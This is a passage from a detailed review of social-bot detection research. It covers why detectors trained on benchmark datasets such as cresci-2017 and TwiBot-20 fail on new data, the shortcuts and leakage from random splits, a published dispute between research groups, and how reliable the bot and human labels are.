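| caverlee-2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The average falls from 0.77 to 0.64. The scores in the middle column are already modest because one forest with a few features has to fit nine different collections at once. The drop can be much larger when the comparison is with a detector made for a single dataset. On caverlee-2011, Hays and colleagues trained a decision tree that applies at most two tests to each account, and it reached 0.90. The forest reached 0.57 on the same dataset without having been trained on it.

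Detectors with scores close to 0.5 can make very different mistakes. On gilani-2017, the accuracy of 0.58 and F1 of 0.22 imply that the forest caught only about 14% of the bots, while flagging few humans. On yang-2013, the accuracy of 0.32 and balanced accuracy of 0.62 imply that it caught about 99% of the bots but also flagged about 75% of the humans. A researcher would therefore underestimate the share of bots with the first forest and overestimate it with the second.

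Three of the datasets did not show the usual fall, and on two of these the forest did better than on its training datasets. Hays and colleagues attribute the exceptions to shared accounts and similar collection methods. This fits cresci-2015 and cresci-2017, which contain the same 3,351 fake followers, so when cresci-2015 is left out, most or all of its bots are still in the training data. Cresci-2017 also overlaps with yang-2013. The explanation fits midterm-2018 less well, because Hays and colleagues attribute that dataset to the research group behind the two Cresci datasets, but Botometer's developers collected it. Its bots may differ from human accounts on the same few counts as bots in the other datasets.

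The main weakness of these experiments is the small number of features. A forest trained on four counts has no data on what an account posts or whom it follows. Hays and colleagues repeated the one-to-one tests with all the features that each pair of datasets shared and got similar results. But many of the datasets contain little beyond profile data, so these tests don't show how well a detector that uses posts and network data would perform.

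### Detectors that use posts and networks

More recent studies still find a drop in performance on new datasets. In *Certainly Bot Or Not?*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained four neural networks on TwiBot-20. Each combined profile data, tweet text and data on who follows whom, and the team extracted the same features from every dataset. AUC was between 0.90 and 0.93 on held-out TwiBot-20 accounts, but only between 0.47 and 0.50 on cresci-2015 and between 0.56 and 0.65 on MGTAB, a newer dataset of 10,199 labelled Twitter accounts.

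Wu and colleagues summarise both sets of results as "around 0.5", which is fair for cresci-2015 but slightly low for MGTAB. On cresci-2015, the networks no longer reliably ranked bots above humans. Recalibrating the scores would not have helped, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. The failure can't be due to missing information, since the simplest of the four designs reached 92% accuracy on cresci-2015 when Wu's team trained it on that dataset.

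The result also supports shared accounts as the explanation. Hays and colleagues found cresci-2015 easy to classify when the training data included cresci-2017, but even a far richer detector did no better than chance on cresci-2015 when trained only on TwiBot-20.

A detector can give confident but wrong scores to unfamiliar accounts. Wu's team looked at 100 bots from each dataset and found that the simplest network's scores for those from MGTAB were mostly close to 0 or 1, even when they were wrong.

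Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, ran the test in the opposite direction, training on cresci-2015 and testing on TwiBot-20. The table compares their results with the accuracy Wu and colleagues measured after training the same designs on TwiBot-20 itself. Both teams averaged five runs, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation.

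| Graph network, tested on TwiBot-20 | Trained on TwiBot-20 | Trained on cresci-2015 |
|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | 0.851 ± 0.007 | 0.627 ± 0.070 |
| RGT | 0.856 ± 0.003 | 0.699 ± 0.094 |
| HGT | 0.846 ± 0.003 | 0.634 ± 0.132 |

Accuracy fell by 16 to 22 points on datasets the detectors had not seen. For comparison, labelling every account a bot would give an accuracy of about 0.56 on TwiBot-20. Runs that differed only in their random seed gave nearly identical results on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the standard deviation was 7 to 13 points, so a single lucky run could make one of these detectors appear to transfer well.

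### More training data, newer bots

Qiao and colleagues also trained detectors on 13 older datasets together and tested them on two later ones, TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23. The bots in Fox8-23 use language models to write their posts. The researchers reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for bots and humans. Their own method, which they designed to transfer to new datasets, did better than the ordinary detectors shown here.

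| Detector | Information used | TwiBot-20 | Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Profile | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| AdaBoost (many weak classifiers combined) | Profile | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Simple neural network | Profile | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa (a small language model) | Posts | 0.49 | 0.80 |

No detector in the table does well on both datasets. The detectors that used profiles did moderately well on TwiBot-20, while the one that used only posts failed there and did well on Fox8-23. The random forest's score of 0.23 is worse than a coin toss, which would score at least 0.33 whatever the share of bots. The neural network averaged 0.52 on Fox8-23, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Someone choosing a detector by its TwiBot-20 result would have picked one poorly suited to the newer bots.

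Qiao's team also asked general language models to label the accounts without any training for the task. GPT-5.4-nano had a macro-F1 of 0.47 on TwiBot-20 and 0.39 on Fox8-23, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 0.39 and 0.57. DeepSeek's accuracy on Fox8-23 was 0.80, but its macro-F1 was so low that it must have been poor at recognising the smaller class. The comparison did not include the largest models, so it is weak evidence of how well those would do.

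Performance can fall even when the training and test accounts come from the same dataset. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) divided the MGTAB benchmark into ten communities of closely connected accounts, trained detectors on one community and tested them on the others. Ordinary graph-based detectors transferred poorly. Part of the drop may be due to the smaller training set, since one community provides much less data than the full benchmark.

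La Gatta et al. ran the most demanding of the recent tests, applying two detectors to accounts from outside Twitter. The accounts came from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social platform with paid participants and 80 bots. Each detector was trained on TwiBot-20, cresci-2017 and caverlee-2011 in turn. BotBuster had accuracies of 0.56, 0.52 and 0.43 respectively, and a random forest called RFS had 0.47, 0.39 and 0.51. Bots made up about 51% of the accounts, so these scores are close to or below what guessing would achieve. RFS scored 0.51 by labelling every account a bot.

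The experiment was an unusually hard test for RFS, because its operators had trained the bots to avoid suspension by a detector of the same design. BotBuster still did little better than chance, although the bots had not been trained to evade a detector of its design. When La Gatta's team retrained both detectors on accounts from the experiment, accuracy on held-out accounts rose to 0.72 for RFS and 0.61 for BotBuster. RFS could therefore learn to recognise many of these bots, but it needed labelled examples from the new platform.

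## Why do detectors score so well on their own datasets?

Much of the high accuracy comes from shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that separates bots from humans in one dataset because of how researchers gathered or labelled the accounts, rather than because the bots are automated. It works just as well on held-out accounts from that dataset, but often fails on accounts from elsewhere. Random splits inflate scores further because they usually put accounts from the same botnet in both the training and test sets.

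The researchers who documented these shortcuts most thoroughly originally wanted to study how harmful information spreads. They needed to remove the bots first, according to Walsh in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*, so they downloaded a dataset from Indiana University's repository, ran an off-the-shelf model and got 99% accuracy. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," recalled Zachary Schutzman, one of the team. A second dataset gave a similar result.

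### The word "earthquake"

Hays and colleagues found the clearest shortcut in cresci-2017. They recorded which words each account had ever tweeted, then used a learning algorithm to find the single word that best separates bots from humans. That word was "earthquake". Labeling every account that had tweeted it as human, and every other account as a bot, gives an accuracy of 0.98. The best published detector for this dataset, a deep neural network, scores only 0.02 higher.

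The humans in cresci-2017 were supposed to be random Twitter users who had answered a simple question from the researchers. After training the tree, Hays and colleagues looked up several of them on Twitter and found that they had tweeted the word "earthquake", and that an automated account had then replied to ask about their situation. The dataset's creators later confirmed that the accounts came from a 2017 project by Avvenuti and colleagues, which gathered reports of natural disasters from social media. Answering is decent evidence that a person runs the account, but only people who had written about earthquakes got the question, so the word marks nearly all the humans and hardly any of the bots.

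Outside this dataset the rule is useless, because it labels everyone who has never mentioned an earthquake a bot.

A second question, whether the account has liked more than 16 tweets, also gives an accuracy of 0.98 on cresci-2017. This rule makes more sense, because software that only posts spam has no need to like anything. But not all bots behave this way. In a 2019 collection of accounts that post links to pornography, most of the bots had liked several tweets. The rule would also flag people who read a lot and seldom react. A social scientist who removed those people before analysing a debate would get biased results if their opinions differed from those of more active users.

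Since two unrelated questions each separate the classes almost perfectly, deleting the earthquake tweets would not repair the dataset.

Although the tree shows that a shortcut is available, the neural network may have learned something subtler. But when one question already classifies 98% of the accounts correctly, a more sophisticated detector can gain at most two percentage points. A near-perfect score on cresci-2017 is therefore very weak evidence that a detector is sophisticated.

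### Simple trees on eleven datasets

To see whether cresci-2017 was unusual, Hays and colleagues trained small decision trees on 11 benchmark datasets. The training algorithm tries the available features and thresholds, picks the yes-or-no question that best separates bots from humans, and repeats the search within each resulting group. The team allowed at most four questions in a row and, for each dataset, reported the shallowest tree that scored within 2.5 percent of their best one.

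To avoid favouring the trees, they gave each one only the kinds of data that the best published detector for that dataset had used, and often less, because many of the published detectors' features were not public. Where a paper gave several results, they used the highest.

The last column below is the tree's accuracy plus the gap that Hays and colleagues report, so it may be off by 0.01 because of rounding. Pan-2019 is drawn largely from older datasets.

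| Dataset | Questions in a row | Tree's accuracy | Tree's balanced accuracy | Best published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| botometer-feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| cresci-rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| pan-2019 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| cresci-stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | none found |
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
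| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

(The paper is inconsistent about midterm-2018. The text says the team found no published score for that dataset alone, but the results list a gap of one point.)

On seven of the ten datasets with a published score, the tree comes within five points of that score. On two of these, yang-2013 and botometer-feedback-2019, accuracy overstates how well the tree detects bots. About 91% of the accounts in yang-2013 are human, so labeling every account human would give an accuracy of 0.91, and the tree's F1 is 19 points below the best published one because it misses many bots. After training on a balanced subsample, a tree came within 3% of the published F1. If the team also tested on the balanced subsample, some of that gain comes from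 the larger share of bots, which raises precision. On botometer-feedback-2019, where 73% of the accounts are human, the tree's F1 is only 0.55.

The tree is far less accurate than the best published detector only on cresci-rtbust-2019, where it is 22 points behind. The bots in this dataset were identified by suspicious patterns in the timing of their retweets, and the best published detector uses the time between an account's retweets. Hays and colleagues suspect that a simple rule using those times would do much better, but they didn't have the data to test this. Their guess is reasonable, and it means that the published 0.93 needs some caution too. If the people who labelled the accounts looked at retweet timing, a detector that uses it is partly reproducing their judgement, and its score is little evidence of how well it detects bots that space out their retweets.

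The single question for TwiBot-20 is whether Twitter has verified the account. This shortcut comes partly from the labelling, because TwiBot-20 automatically labelled verified accounts human. It had crowdworkers label the other accounts and discarded those on which they did not agree enough, which could remove unverified people from the dataset but not verified ones. The crawl also started from well-known, verified users, who probably follow many other verified users.

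This tree has an accuracy of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on a test set with slightly more bots than humans. These scores imply that it catches almost every bot but also flags about 40% of the humans, presumably those without a badge. Only a small minority of Twitter users had a badge at the time, so the same rule would label nearly everyone on the platform a bot.

For caverlee-2011, the tree checks whether the account was created after 27 November 2009 and whether it follows more than 508 others. The decoy accounts for this dataset began operating in December 2009, and very few of the bots were more than a month old when the collection began. Hays and colleagues suggest that Twitter suspends spam accounts quickly, so those still active enough to be caught by the decoys were mostly new. Spam accounts may generally be young, but a fixed date becomes outdated immediately as a test for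 this, because every account created since then falls on the same side of the cutoff as the bots.

The results also vary with how researchers collected the accounts, a pattern that Hays and colleagues do not discuss. On caverlee-2011, cresci-2015 and cresci-2017, where the bots and the humans came from different sources, the trees' balanced accuracy is between 0.90 and 0.98. On TwiBot-20, gilani-2017, cresci-rtbust-2019 and yang-2013, where both came from a single pool, it is between 0.71 and 0.80. Midterm-2018, at 0.95, is a mixed case, because both came from the same election debate but its makers identified the bots and the humans in different ways. One would expect this pattern if differences in collection provide many of the shortcuts. But with only eight datasets, it could have another cause, for instance that the separately collected bots were more blatant.

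If a simple rule does well within a dataset and more flexible detectors trained on that dataset fail elsewhere, the dataset probably covers only a narrow part of the problem. Hays and colleagues rely on both results because high scores from simple rules could also mean that bots are easy to recognise. If bots were easy to recognise, the rules, or at least the flexible detectors, should also work on other datasets, but the leave-one-out tests showed that they mostly don't.

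### Telling which dataset an account came from

One response to narrow datasets is to combine them. Some detectors, including Botometer, also use a separate classifier for each type of bot, such as spammers, fake followers and political bots. A classifier trained on several sets of spammers is meant to learn what spammers have in common.

Hays and colleagues first checked whether each type of bot is easy to separate from humans, and found that most are. On data with equal numbers of bots and humans, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, small decision trees scored 0.94 for fake followers, 0.89 for spammers and 0.86 for the bots of caverlee-2011. The tree for political bots scored 1.00, perhaps because that group was small. Financial bots were the hardest to separate, at 0.73.

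In the next test, the team took accounts of one type (only bots or only humans) from several datasets and trained a small decision tree to predict which dataset each account came from. Balanced accuracy here is the share of each dataset's accounts that the tree assigns correctly, averaged over the datasets.

| Accounts | Datasets | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
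| Spammers | 7 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Fake followers | 2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Other bots | 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Humans | 6 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

A decision tree with at most four questions in a row identified which of the seven spam datasets an account came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.75. If the datasets were random samples of the same population of spammers, no classifier could do better than guessing. The tree's overall accuracy was 0.97, so its errors must be concentrated in at least two small datasets. It used clues like those in the earlier examples. The bots that posted links to pornography had liked several tweets, and the retweeters of the candidate in Rome often tweeted in Italian, while other spammers wrote in English or posted only links. One question was enough to tell the fake followers in cresci-2015 from a later set that other researchers bought.

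When datasets are pooled, a detector that can recognise where an account came from doesn't have to find anything that bots have in common. It can learn a separate rule for each source, and all of those rules may fail on the next dataset. The risk is greatest when a source contains only bots or only humans. The 991 accounts that retweeted the candidate in Rome are all bots, and the accounts from the earthquake project are all human, so recognising either source is enough to label its accounts correctly. Hays and colleagues conclude that adding even many more datasets would not help much if researchers gathered them in similarly simple ways.

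However, either bad sampling or real variety could produce this test result. Two botnets with different operators and purposes would be easy to tell apart even if a researcher had collected both perfectly. The fake followers in the test came from different sellers and years, and sellers may well have changed how they build accounts in the meantime.

The tree also assigned humans from six datasets to the right dataset much more often than chance, although the score was lower. This result is more revealing because ordinary users aren't created in batches. Their accounts differed between datasets because each team had found its humans in a different part of Twitter.

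### Why a random split rewards memorising a botnet

Randomly splitting accounts into training and test sets gives a fair test if each account is an independent draw from the population of interest. Accounts in a botnet are not independent, because one operator usually creates and runs them all.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 humans and five botnets of 20 accounts each (the numbers are invented). The operator of each botnet created all its accounts on one day, a different day for each botnet, while the humans joined on days scattered over ten years. Two researchers build detectors for this dataset:

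- The first detector memorises dates. It flags an account if it joined on the same day as a bot in the training data.
- The second looks for accounts that post around the clock. It catches 80% of the bots in any botnet and wrongly flags 10% of humans.

With a random split of 80% for training and 20% for testing, the test set has about 20 humans and 20 bots, four from each botnet. The other 16 members of each botnet are in the training data, so the first detector has all five dates and catches all 20 bots. It rarely flags a human by mistake, because the chance that someone joined on one of five particular days in ten years is about 0.1%.

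Suppose the researchers train on four botnets, then test on the fifth and on 20 humans who were not in the training data. The fifth botnet's date did not appear in the first detector's training data, so the detector catches none of that botnet's bots.

| Detector | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, new botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises sign-up dates | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Looks for round-the-clock posting | 0.85 | 0.85 |

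The wrong detector ranks first under the random split. The example is extreme, since real detectors combine many features and real botnets are less tidy. But a learning algorithm that minimizes errors on its training data will rely on the dates rather than the posting times, and a random test set won't reveal the problem.

Even when a botnet is small, a bot in the test set usually has fellow members in the training data. With a random 80/20 split, the chance that it has none is about 0.2^(n−1) for a botnet of n accounts, which is 20% for two accounts, 0.16% for five and about one in two million for ten. The groups in cresci-2017 are far larger. Of the 3,457 accounts that promoted the app for hiring artists, a random split puts about 690 in the test set and 2,770 in the training data. This helps explain why the detector in the LOBO study scored so well on mixed data but caught almost none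 of what are probably the same app promoters when they were missing from its training data.

Changing the random seed or using five-fold cross-validation does not test a detector on new botnets, because every fold contains members of the same botnets. The scores will agree closely from fold to fold, which can make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

### The same fault in other sciences

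Machine learning researchers call this kind of fault data leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it as a spurious relationship between the features and the outcome being predicted that arises from data collection, sampling or preparation. Leakage usually inflates the reported performance because this relationship is absent from the population that the scientific claim is about.

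A survey of 22 papers that had documented errors in 17 fields found leakage in every field. The errors affected 294 studies in total. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. The list does not include bot detection, but it does include computer security, where a 2022 review found leakage or related pitfalls in 22 of 30 papers.

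Medicine and biology have problems similar to the botnet problem. In one study of tissue images, images of the same patients appeared in both the training and the test set, although the claim was about new patients. Proteins from the same family cause a similar problem when researchers predict protein function. The remedy is to put all the data from a patient or protein family in either the training set or the test set, and the same can be done with a botnet. This requires knowing which accounts belong together, but Kapoor and Narayanan note that researchers often don't know how their samples depend on one another. A crawl such as TwiBot-20 could include several members of a botnet that nobody has noticed.

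Kapoor and Narayanan treat dependence between training and test samples as harmless only if the claim is about data with the same dependence. So an accuracy of 0.98 can be a fair estimate for a platform that has found part of a botnet and wants to find the rest, but it is misleading as an estimate of how well the detector finds bots in general.

The verified badge in TwiBot-20 resembles another kind of leakage, in which a feature stands in for the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. Patients take the drugs as a result of the diagnosis, whereas the badge in TwiBot-20 determined the label, but both features inflate the score.

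Leaving out hard cases can also make a test too easy. Some studies on predicting autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. TwiBot-20 left out accounts on which the crowdworkers disagreed too much, which are probably the hardest to classify. The remaining accounts are therefore easier for any detector to classify than accounts on Twitter as a whole.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predicted civil wars, in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantially better. The comparison between small trees and neural networks raises a similar doubt about bot detection, but it is less conclusive because nobody can go back and draw the humans in cresci-2017 at random, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan could fix the errors in the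 civil war studies and calculate the right scores.

### The reply from Cresci and colleagues

The paper by Hays and colleagues won a best paper award at the 2023 Web Conference, as Fast Company reported, and drew a long and rather angry reply. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) accused the Hays paper of factual errors, unfair methods and a distorted picture of the field. They criticised Gallwitz and Kreil even more harshly. All six critics know the subject well and have a stake in it, since four helped make cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 and the other two helped develop Botometer. They changed their charges as they revised the text, and *Social Science Computer Review* published the final version in September 2025.

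Hays and colleagues first guessed that the human accounts in cresci-2017 came from an older earthquake project by some of the same researchers. An early version of the critics' reply pointed to the 2017 project instead. Hays and colleagues corrected the source in a footnote, and the latest version of the reply no longer raises the error. The correction doesn't weaken Hays and colleagues' argument, because it confirms that the accounts came from a project on natural disasters.

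In the 2024 version, Cresci and colleagues accused Hays and colleagues of feature leakage. By this they mean that a detector relies on information it would not have when labelling new accounts, or on knowledge of how the data was collected. In their view, the decision trees relied on such spurious signals, for example the verified badge, which made the limitations of better detectors look greater than they are.

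The first part of that definition doesn't fit, because a detector in use at the time could read an account's tweets and see its badge. The second part fits better, since "earthquake" does reflect how the accounts were collected. But Hays and colleagues say they inspected the accounts only after training the tree, so the algorithm found the word without help from anyone who knew its origin. Any detector trained on the same tweets could find it too. If there is leakage, it is in the dataset, and it may have inflated the published scores as well as the trees' scores. The experiment was meant to show this problem, and Hays and colleagues state that they don't recommend the trees as bot detectors.

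In the latest version, the critics treat the problem mainly as "model drift", meaning a mismatch between a detector's training data and the accounts it later labels. This is much closer to what Hays and colleagues had argued.

Cresci and colleagues also call it unfair to compare overfitted classifiers, which depend on quirks of their training data, with general state-of-the-art models. That would be a good objection if the trees had been compared with a detector built for all of Twitter, but Hays and colleagues looked for published results on each dataset alone. In five cases, the best result came from the people who made the dataset, who for cresci-2015 include four of these critics.

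The critics object in particular to classifiers with as few as four features, which seems to describe the random forests in the cross-dataset tests. The objection to those is partly fair, because four counts from a profile leave out most of what an account does. But detectors that used text and network data later performed badly on new datasets too.

Hays and colleagues can also be criticized for using old data. Their 11 datasets date from 2011 to 2020, and the accounts in them are often several years older than the datasets, so tests on this data can't show how detectors cope with current bots. But Hays and colleagues were examining the benchmarks that other researchers rely on. They included a dataset only if they had found it in several peer-reviewed papers, and of the 58 papers they found that used at least one of these datasets, 26 had appeared since 2020. Old data is a weakness of those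 papers too. The criticism would be stronger if someone had shown that newer benchmarks are free of shortcuts.

In their reply, Cresci and colleagues also accuse Hays and colleagues, mostly wrongly, of misrepresenting the field as one that celebrates near-perfect scores without reflection. They provide a useful list of warnings about supervised detectors going back to 2013, but Hays and colleagues had already cited several of these, including the LOBO study, and had written that researchers "certainly do not consider the problem solved". The contribution they described as new, to the best of their knowledge, was tracing the failures to simple methods of sampling and labelling.

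A better objection is that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors but drew conclusions about bot detection as a whole. Unsupervised detectors look for groups of accounts that behave alike. They don't train on labels, so they can't learn from them to treat the word "earthquake" as a sign of a human account. The experiments don't show how well these detectors work on new datasets. But researchers score them on the same benchmark datasets, so the choice of bots can affect their scores too.

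The critics still accept the main finding that supervised detectors generalise poorly. They say this problem was already known, and they call the failure in the cross-dataset tests unsurprising. The two sides disagree about why the detectors generalise poorly and who is to blame.

Cresci and colleagues attribute the high scores to traits that the accounts in a botnet share. These accounts have the same operator and goal, so they resemble each other in ways that set them apart from other accounts. A dataset that contains the botnet will contain those traits, however carefully someone collected it. Cresci and colleagues add that nobody can build a complete dataset, because that would take a random sample of all bots, and the operators of malicious bots try to stay hidden. Researchers don't know how many accounts belong to the botnets they have found, let alone how many botnets they have missed.

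The strongest part of the reply is that botnets run by different operators naturally differ. This explains much of the result of the dataset-of-origin test, since its seven sets of spammers had different operators. It also makes random splits look like a worse test, because a detector can memorise botnets that are naturally distinctive.

Botnets do not explain the shortcuts on the human side. The word "earthquake" marks people whom one project happened to contact, and the badge marks people whom TwiBot-20 labeled human. The differences between the humans in the six datasets also have nothing to do with botnets.

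Schutzman told Walsh that researchers could build far more reliable models if platforms shared what they know or suspect about bots. That would help, but platforms can share only the botnets they have found, so the critics are probably right that a complete collection of bots can't be assembled. Ordinary users are much easier to sample, because most of them aren't hiding. In a sample of Twitter's live stream, like the one behind gilani-2017, the humans aren't all linked to the same earthquake, though the sample still contains only the bots that happened to be active and that the labellers recognised.

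## How reliable are the bot and human labels?

For most benchmark datasets, nobody knows how many labels are wrong. Only an account's operator knows for certain whether software runs it, so researchers have to infer this from how the account behaves or where they found it. TwiBot-22's labels have been compared with expert judgement, and about one in ten differed, though the experts can be wrong too.

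### What each labelling method catches

Hays and colleagues found that in most datasets, researchers or crowdworkers looked at each account and decided whether it was a bot or a human. Other teams labeled each account according to its source.

| Method | Example | Accounts it catches | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labelling | gilani-2017, TwiBot-20 | Those that fit the labellers' idea of a bot | Convincing bots pass as human; unusual people become bots |
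| Decoy accounts (honeypots) | caverlee-2011 | Those that follow or message strangers indiscriminately | Pushy human marketers become bots |
| Purchases | fake followers in cresci-2015 | The stock of a few sellers | A person may run a fake account by hand |
| Blacklisted links | yang-2013 | Those that post known malicious links | Hacked users become bots; bots that post other things become human |
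| Self-declaration | botwiki-2019 | Bots that make no secret of it | Few wrong labels, but no deceptive bots |
| Program trained on expert labels | TwiBot-22 | Those that resemble the experts' examples | The program copies the experts' mistakes and adds its own |

Self-declared bots probably have the most trustworthy labels, since few people falsely claim that their account is a bot. But there aren't many of them. Botwiki-2019 has about 700, including accounts that post generative art or announce world holidays. Even fewer self-declared bots with machine-written text were available. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes a series of detection studies that all built on the same 23 self-disclosed accounts.

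The decoy accounts behind caverlee-2011 posted random messages and were meant to catch "content polluters". Lee and colleagues assumed that ordinary users would have no reason to approach them. That may be true, but the many people who use Twitter to sell things might. One account they caught used software to advertise a Twitter management tool several times an hour, but its owner had also complained about being charged $199 for a $19.90 lunch.

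The human labels in caverlee-2011 are no more reliable. The team picked 19,297 random users, waited three months and labeled the 19,276 who were still active as legitimate. But Twitter eventually suspended only 23% of the accounts that the decoys had caught, so most of those content polluters would have passed the same test.

Later users of the data treated content polluters as bots. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, these accounts became the largest group of "bots" in Botometer's training data, although the original study never claimed that they were automated. The training data also included accounts labelled as bots because they seemed to have joined "follow trains", which human activists use to gain followers quickly.

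Another possible source of labels is Twitter users themselves, who often accuse each other of being bots. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected 22 million English replies containing the word "bot", posted between 2007 and 2022. They trained a language model on 2,000 hand-labelled examples, and it identified about 9 million accusations. People mostly used the word to insult others by denying that they were human, and the researchers advise against using accusations naively to train or test detectors.

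### How crowdworkers labelled TwiBot-20

Feng and colleagues gave the crowdworkers who labeled TwiBot-20 five signs of a bot: unoriginal or irrelevant tweets, highly automated activity, links to phishing sites or advertisements, repeated identical tweets, and irrelevant links. Only one of these signs is about automation, and a person who posts the same offer every morning fits at least two of the others.

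The team then settled each label as follows:

1. If Twitter had verified the account, it was human.
2. For the rest, if at least four of five crowdworkers agreed, their answer became the label.
3. If fewer agreed, the researchers sent the account a simple question by direct message and judged any reply.
4. They examined the remaining accounts themselves and kept only those on which they reached a consensus.

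TwiBot-20's rule that verified accounts are human lets detectors use verification as a shortcut, and it also conflicts with how other datasets are labelled. Under this rule, a broadcaster's verified, automated news feed is human, whereas the students who labelled gilani-2017 classified some accounts with millions of followers as bots. A detector trained on both datasets would be trained on opposite labels for similar accounts.

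The vote in the second step helps less if the crowdworkers make the same mistakes. They had to get more than 80% of a set of test questions right. Suppose each is right about 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. At least four of the five would then agree on the right label for 73.7% of accounts and on the wrong one for 0.7%, so fewer than 1% of the labels settled by the vote would be wrong. But if all five have read in the same guidelines that repeated advertisements indicate a bot, they will all mistake a shopkeeper who posts repeated advertisements for a bot. The high agreement between labellers that some datasets report is therefore weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

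Feng and colleagues checked their labels against what earlier papers had reported about bots. As expected, the accounts labelled as bots had fewer followers relative to the number of accounts they followed, and slightly more random usernames. Unexpectedly, they had also posted fewer tweets than the accounts labelled as human. The team took the first two results as support for the labels and explained the third by saying that bots had evolved to avoid detection. That may be so, but the test can't reveal bad labels if any result that contradicts earlier papers is explained as a change in bots.

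### How a program labelled TwiBot-22

For TwiBot-22, Feng and colleagues had five experts label each of 1,000 random accounts and took the majority answer. The 17 experts were researchers from their own group, all active Twitter users who had run experiments on TwiBot-20. The team set aside 200 of the labeled accounts for checking and used the other 800 to train seven classifiers. They discarded the least certain 40% of each classifier's predictions. They also wrote eight rules by hand, based on signals such as spam keywords and verified status.

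A program called Snorkel combined these noisy votes into a probability for each account, and a small neural network trained on those probabilities produced the final labels. This approach, known as weak supervision, makes it practical to produce a million labels, but its only information about bots comes from 800 examples and eight rules.

The final labels matched the experts' labels on 181 of the 200 accounts set aside (90.5%). With so few accounts, the true figure could easily be four points higher or lower. This agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because 86% of the accounts in the finished dataset are labeled human. If the experts' sample had a similar share, labeling every account human would have matched the experts' labels about 86% of the time.

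The errors could also be concentrated among the accounts labelled as bots. At an error rate of 9.5%, about 95,000 of the million labels are wrong. If half of those errors are humans labelled as bots, they make up about a third of the dataset's 139,943 bot labels.

Feng and colleagues compare their 90.5% with an "80% accuracy standard" in TwiBot-20 and conclude that label quality has improved considerably. The two figures aren't comparable, because 80% was the pass mark for crowdworkers on questions with clear answers, and nobody had measured the accuracy of the finished TwiBot-20 labels. In a more useful check, six researchers judged 500 accounts from each dataset, with three judges per account, and found the TwiBot-22 labels more accurate and consistent. However, most of the six had published on bot detection, so they may share the labellers' idea of what a bot looks like.

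### How well people recognise bots

Labellers may also be biased against accounts they disagree with. Wischnewski (2022), in *Misinformation on social media*, includes an experiment, first published with three colleagues in 2021, in which 151 Americans rated 24 invented Twitter profiles. Six profiles looked like bots, six looked human and twelve were ambiguous, according to a pretest. Half of each kind posted as Democrats and half as Republicans. Participants rated each profile from 0 (bot) to 100 (human), with these average results:

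| Profile | Participant's own party | Opposing party | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a bot | 39.7 | 31.6 | 8.1 |
| Ambiguous | 57.4 | 52.4 | 5.0 |
| Looks human | 76.6 | 70.4 | 6.2 |

All three differences were statistically significant in direct comparisons. But party had no significant overall effect (p = 0.39) in the main analysis, which also accounted for age, social media use and prior knowledge of bots. The bias was stronger among people who already knew about social bots and those who spent more time on social media. Assenmacher and colleagues therefore describe it as a finding about experienced users, while Hays and colleagues cite it as evidence that human labellers in general are biased. The distinction hardly matters for judging dataset labels, because about 86% of the participants already knew about social bots and the people who label datasets are experienced users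 too.

The bias was modest, and on average it did not move the ambiguous profiles below 50. It matters most for accounts that labellers find hard to classify. The experiment also can't measure how accurate people are, because nobody ran the profiles and the "right" answers came from the pretest.

A follow-up with 223 American Twitter users again found that people saw profiles from their own political side as more human. *Not our kind of crowd!* later reported that partisanship also distorts people's ability to identify bots. The bias may also affect which accounts people check. In a University of Duisburg-Essen study (2021), participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm an opinion they already held. This could bias the botometer-feedback-2019 dataset, which consists of accounts that Botometer users chose to look up and complain about.

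Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that labellers also expect far too many bots. Suppose a clue, such as digits in a username, is twice as common among bots as among humans. A labeller who believes half of all accounts are bots should give an account with that clue a 67% chance of being a bot. If only a tenth of all accounts are bots, the chance is 18%.

Language models have made the task harder. In 2024, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, found that more than 1,000 participants did poorly at telling bot posts from human ones in discussion threads. Newer tests give mixed results:

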